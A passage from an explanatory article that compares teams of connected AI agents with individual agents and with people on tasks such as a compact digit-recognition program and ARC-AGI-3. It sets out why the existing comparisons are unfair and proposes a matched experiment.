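None of these studies compares connected AI agents with connected people. The closest comparison comes from a contest to write the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with 99.4 percent accuracy. The program written by a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four separate agents and 2,461 for the best-known human solution. But the human solution came from an existing open-source project, and its author was not part of a team with the same time limit and scoring system. The human figures for ARC-AGI-3 come from individual players, and Colas and colleagues have not yet tested their sharing rules on groups of people.

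A fair comparison would give people and AI agents the same task, time and shared record. It would also include groups of people and groups of agents that couldn't share, because connected agents might beat connected people only because each agent is better at the task. Researchers could then compare how much sharing improved the scores of people and of agents. Derex and Boyd's remedy game would be a good first task, since they have already measured how students do with full and partial contact.
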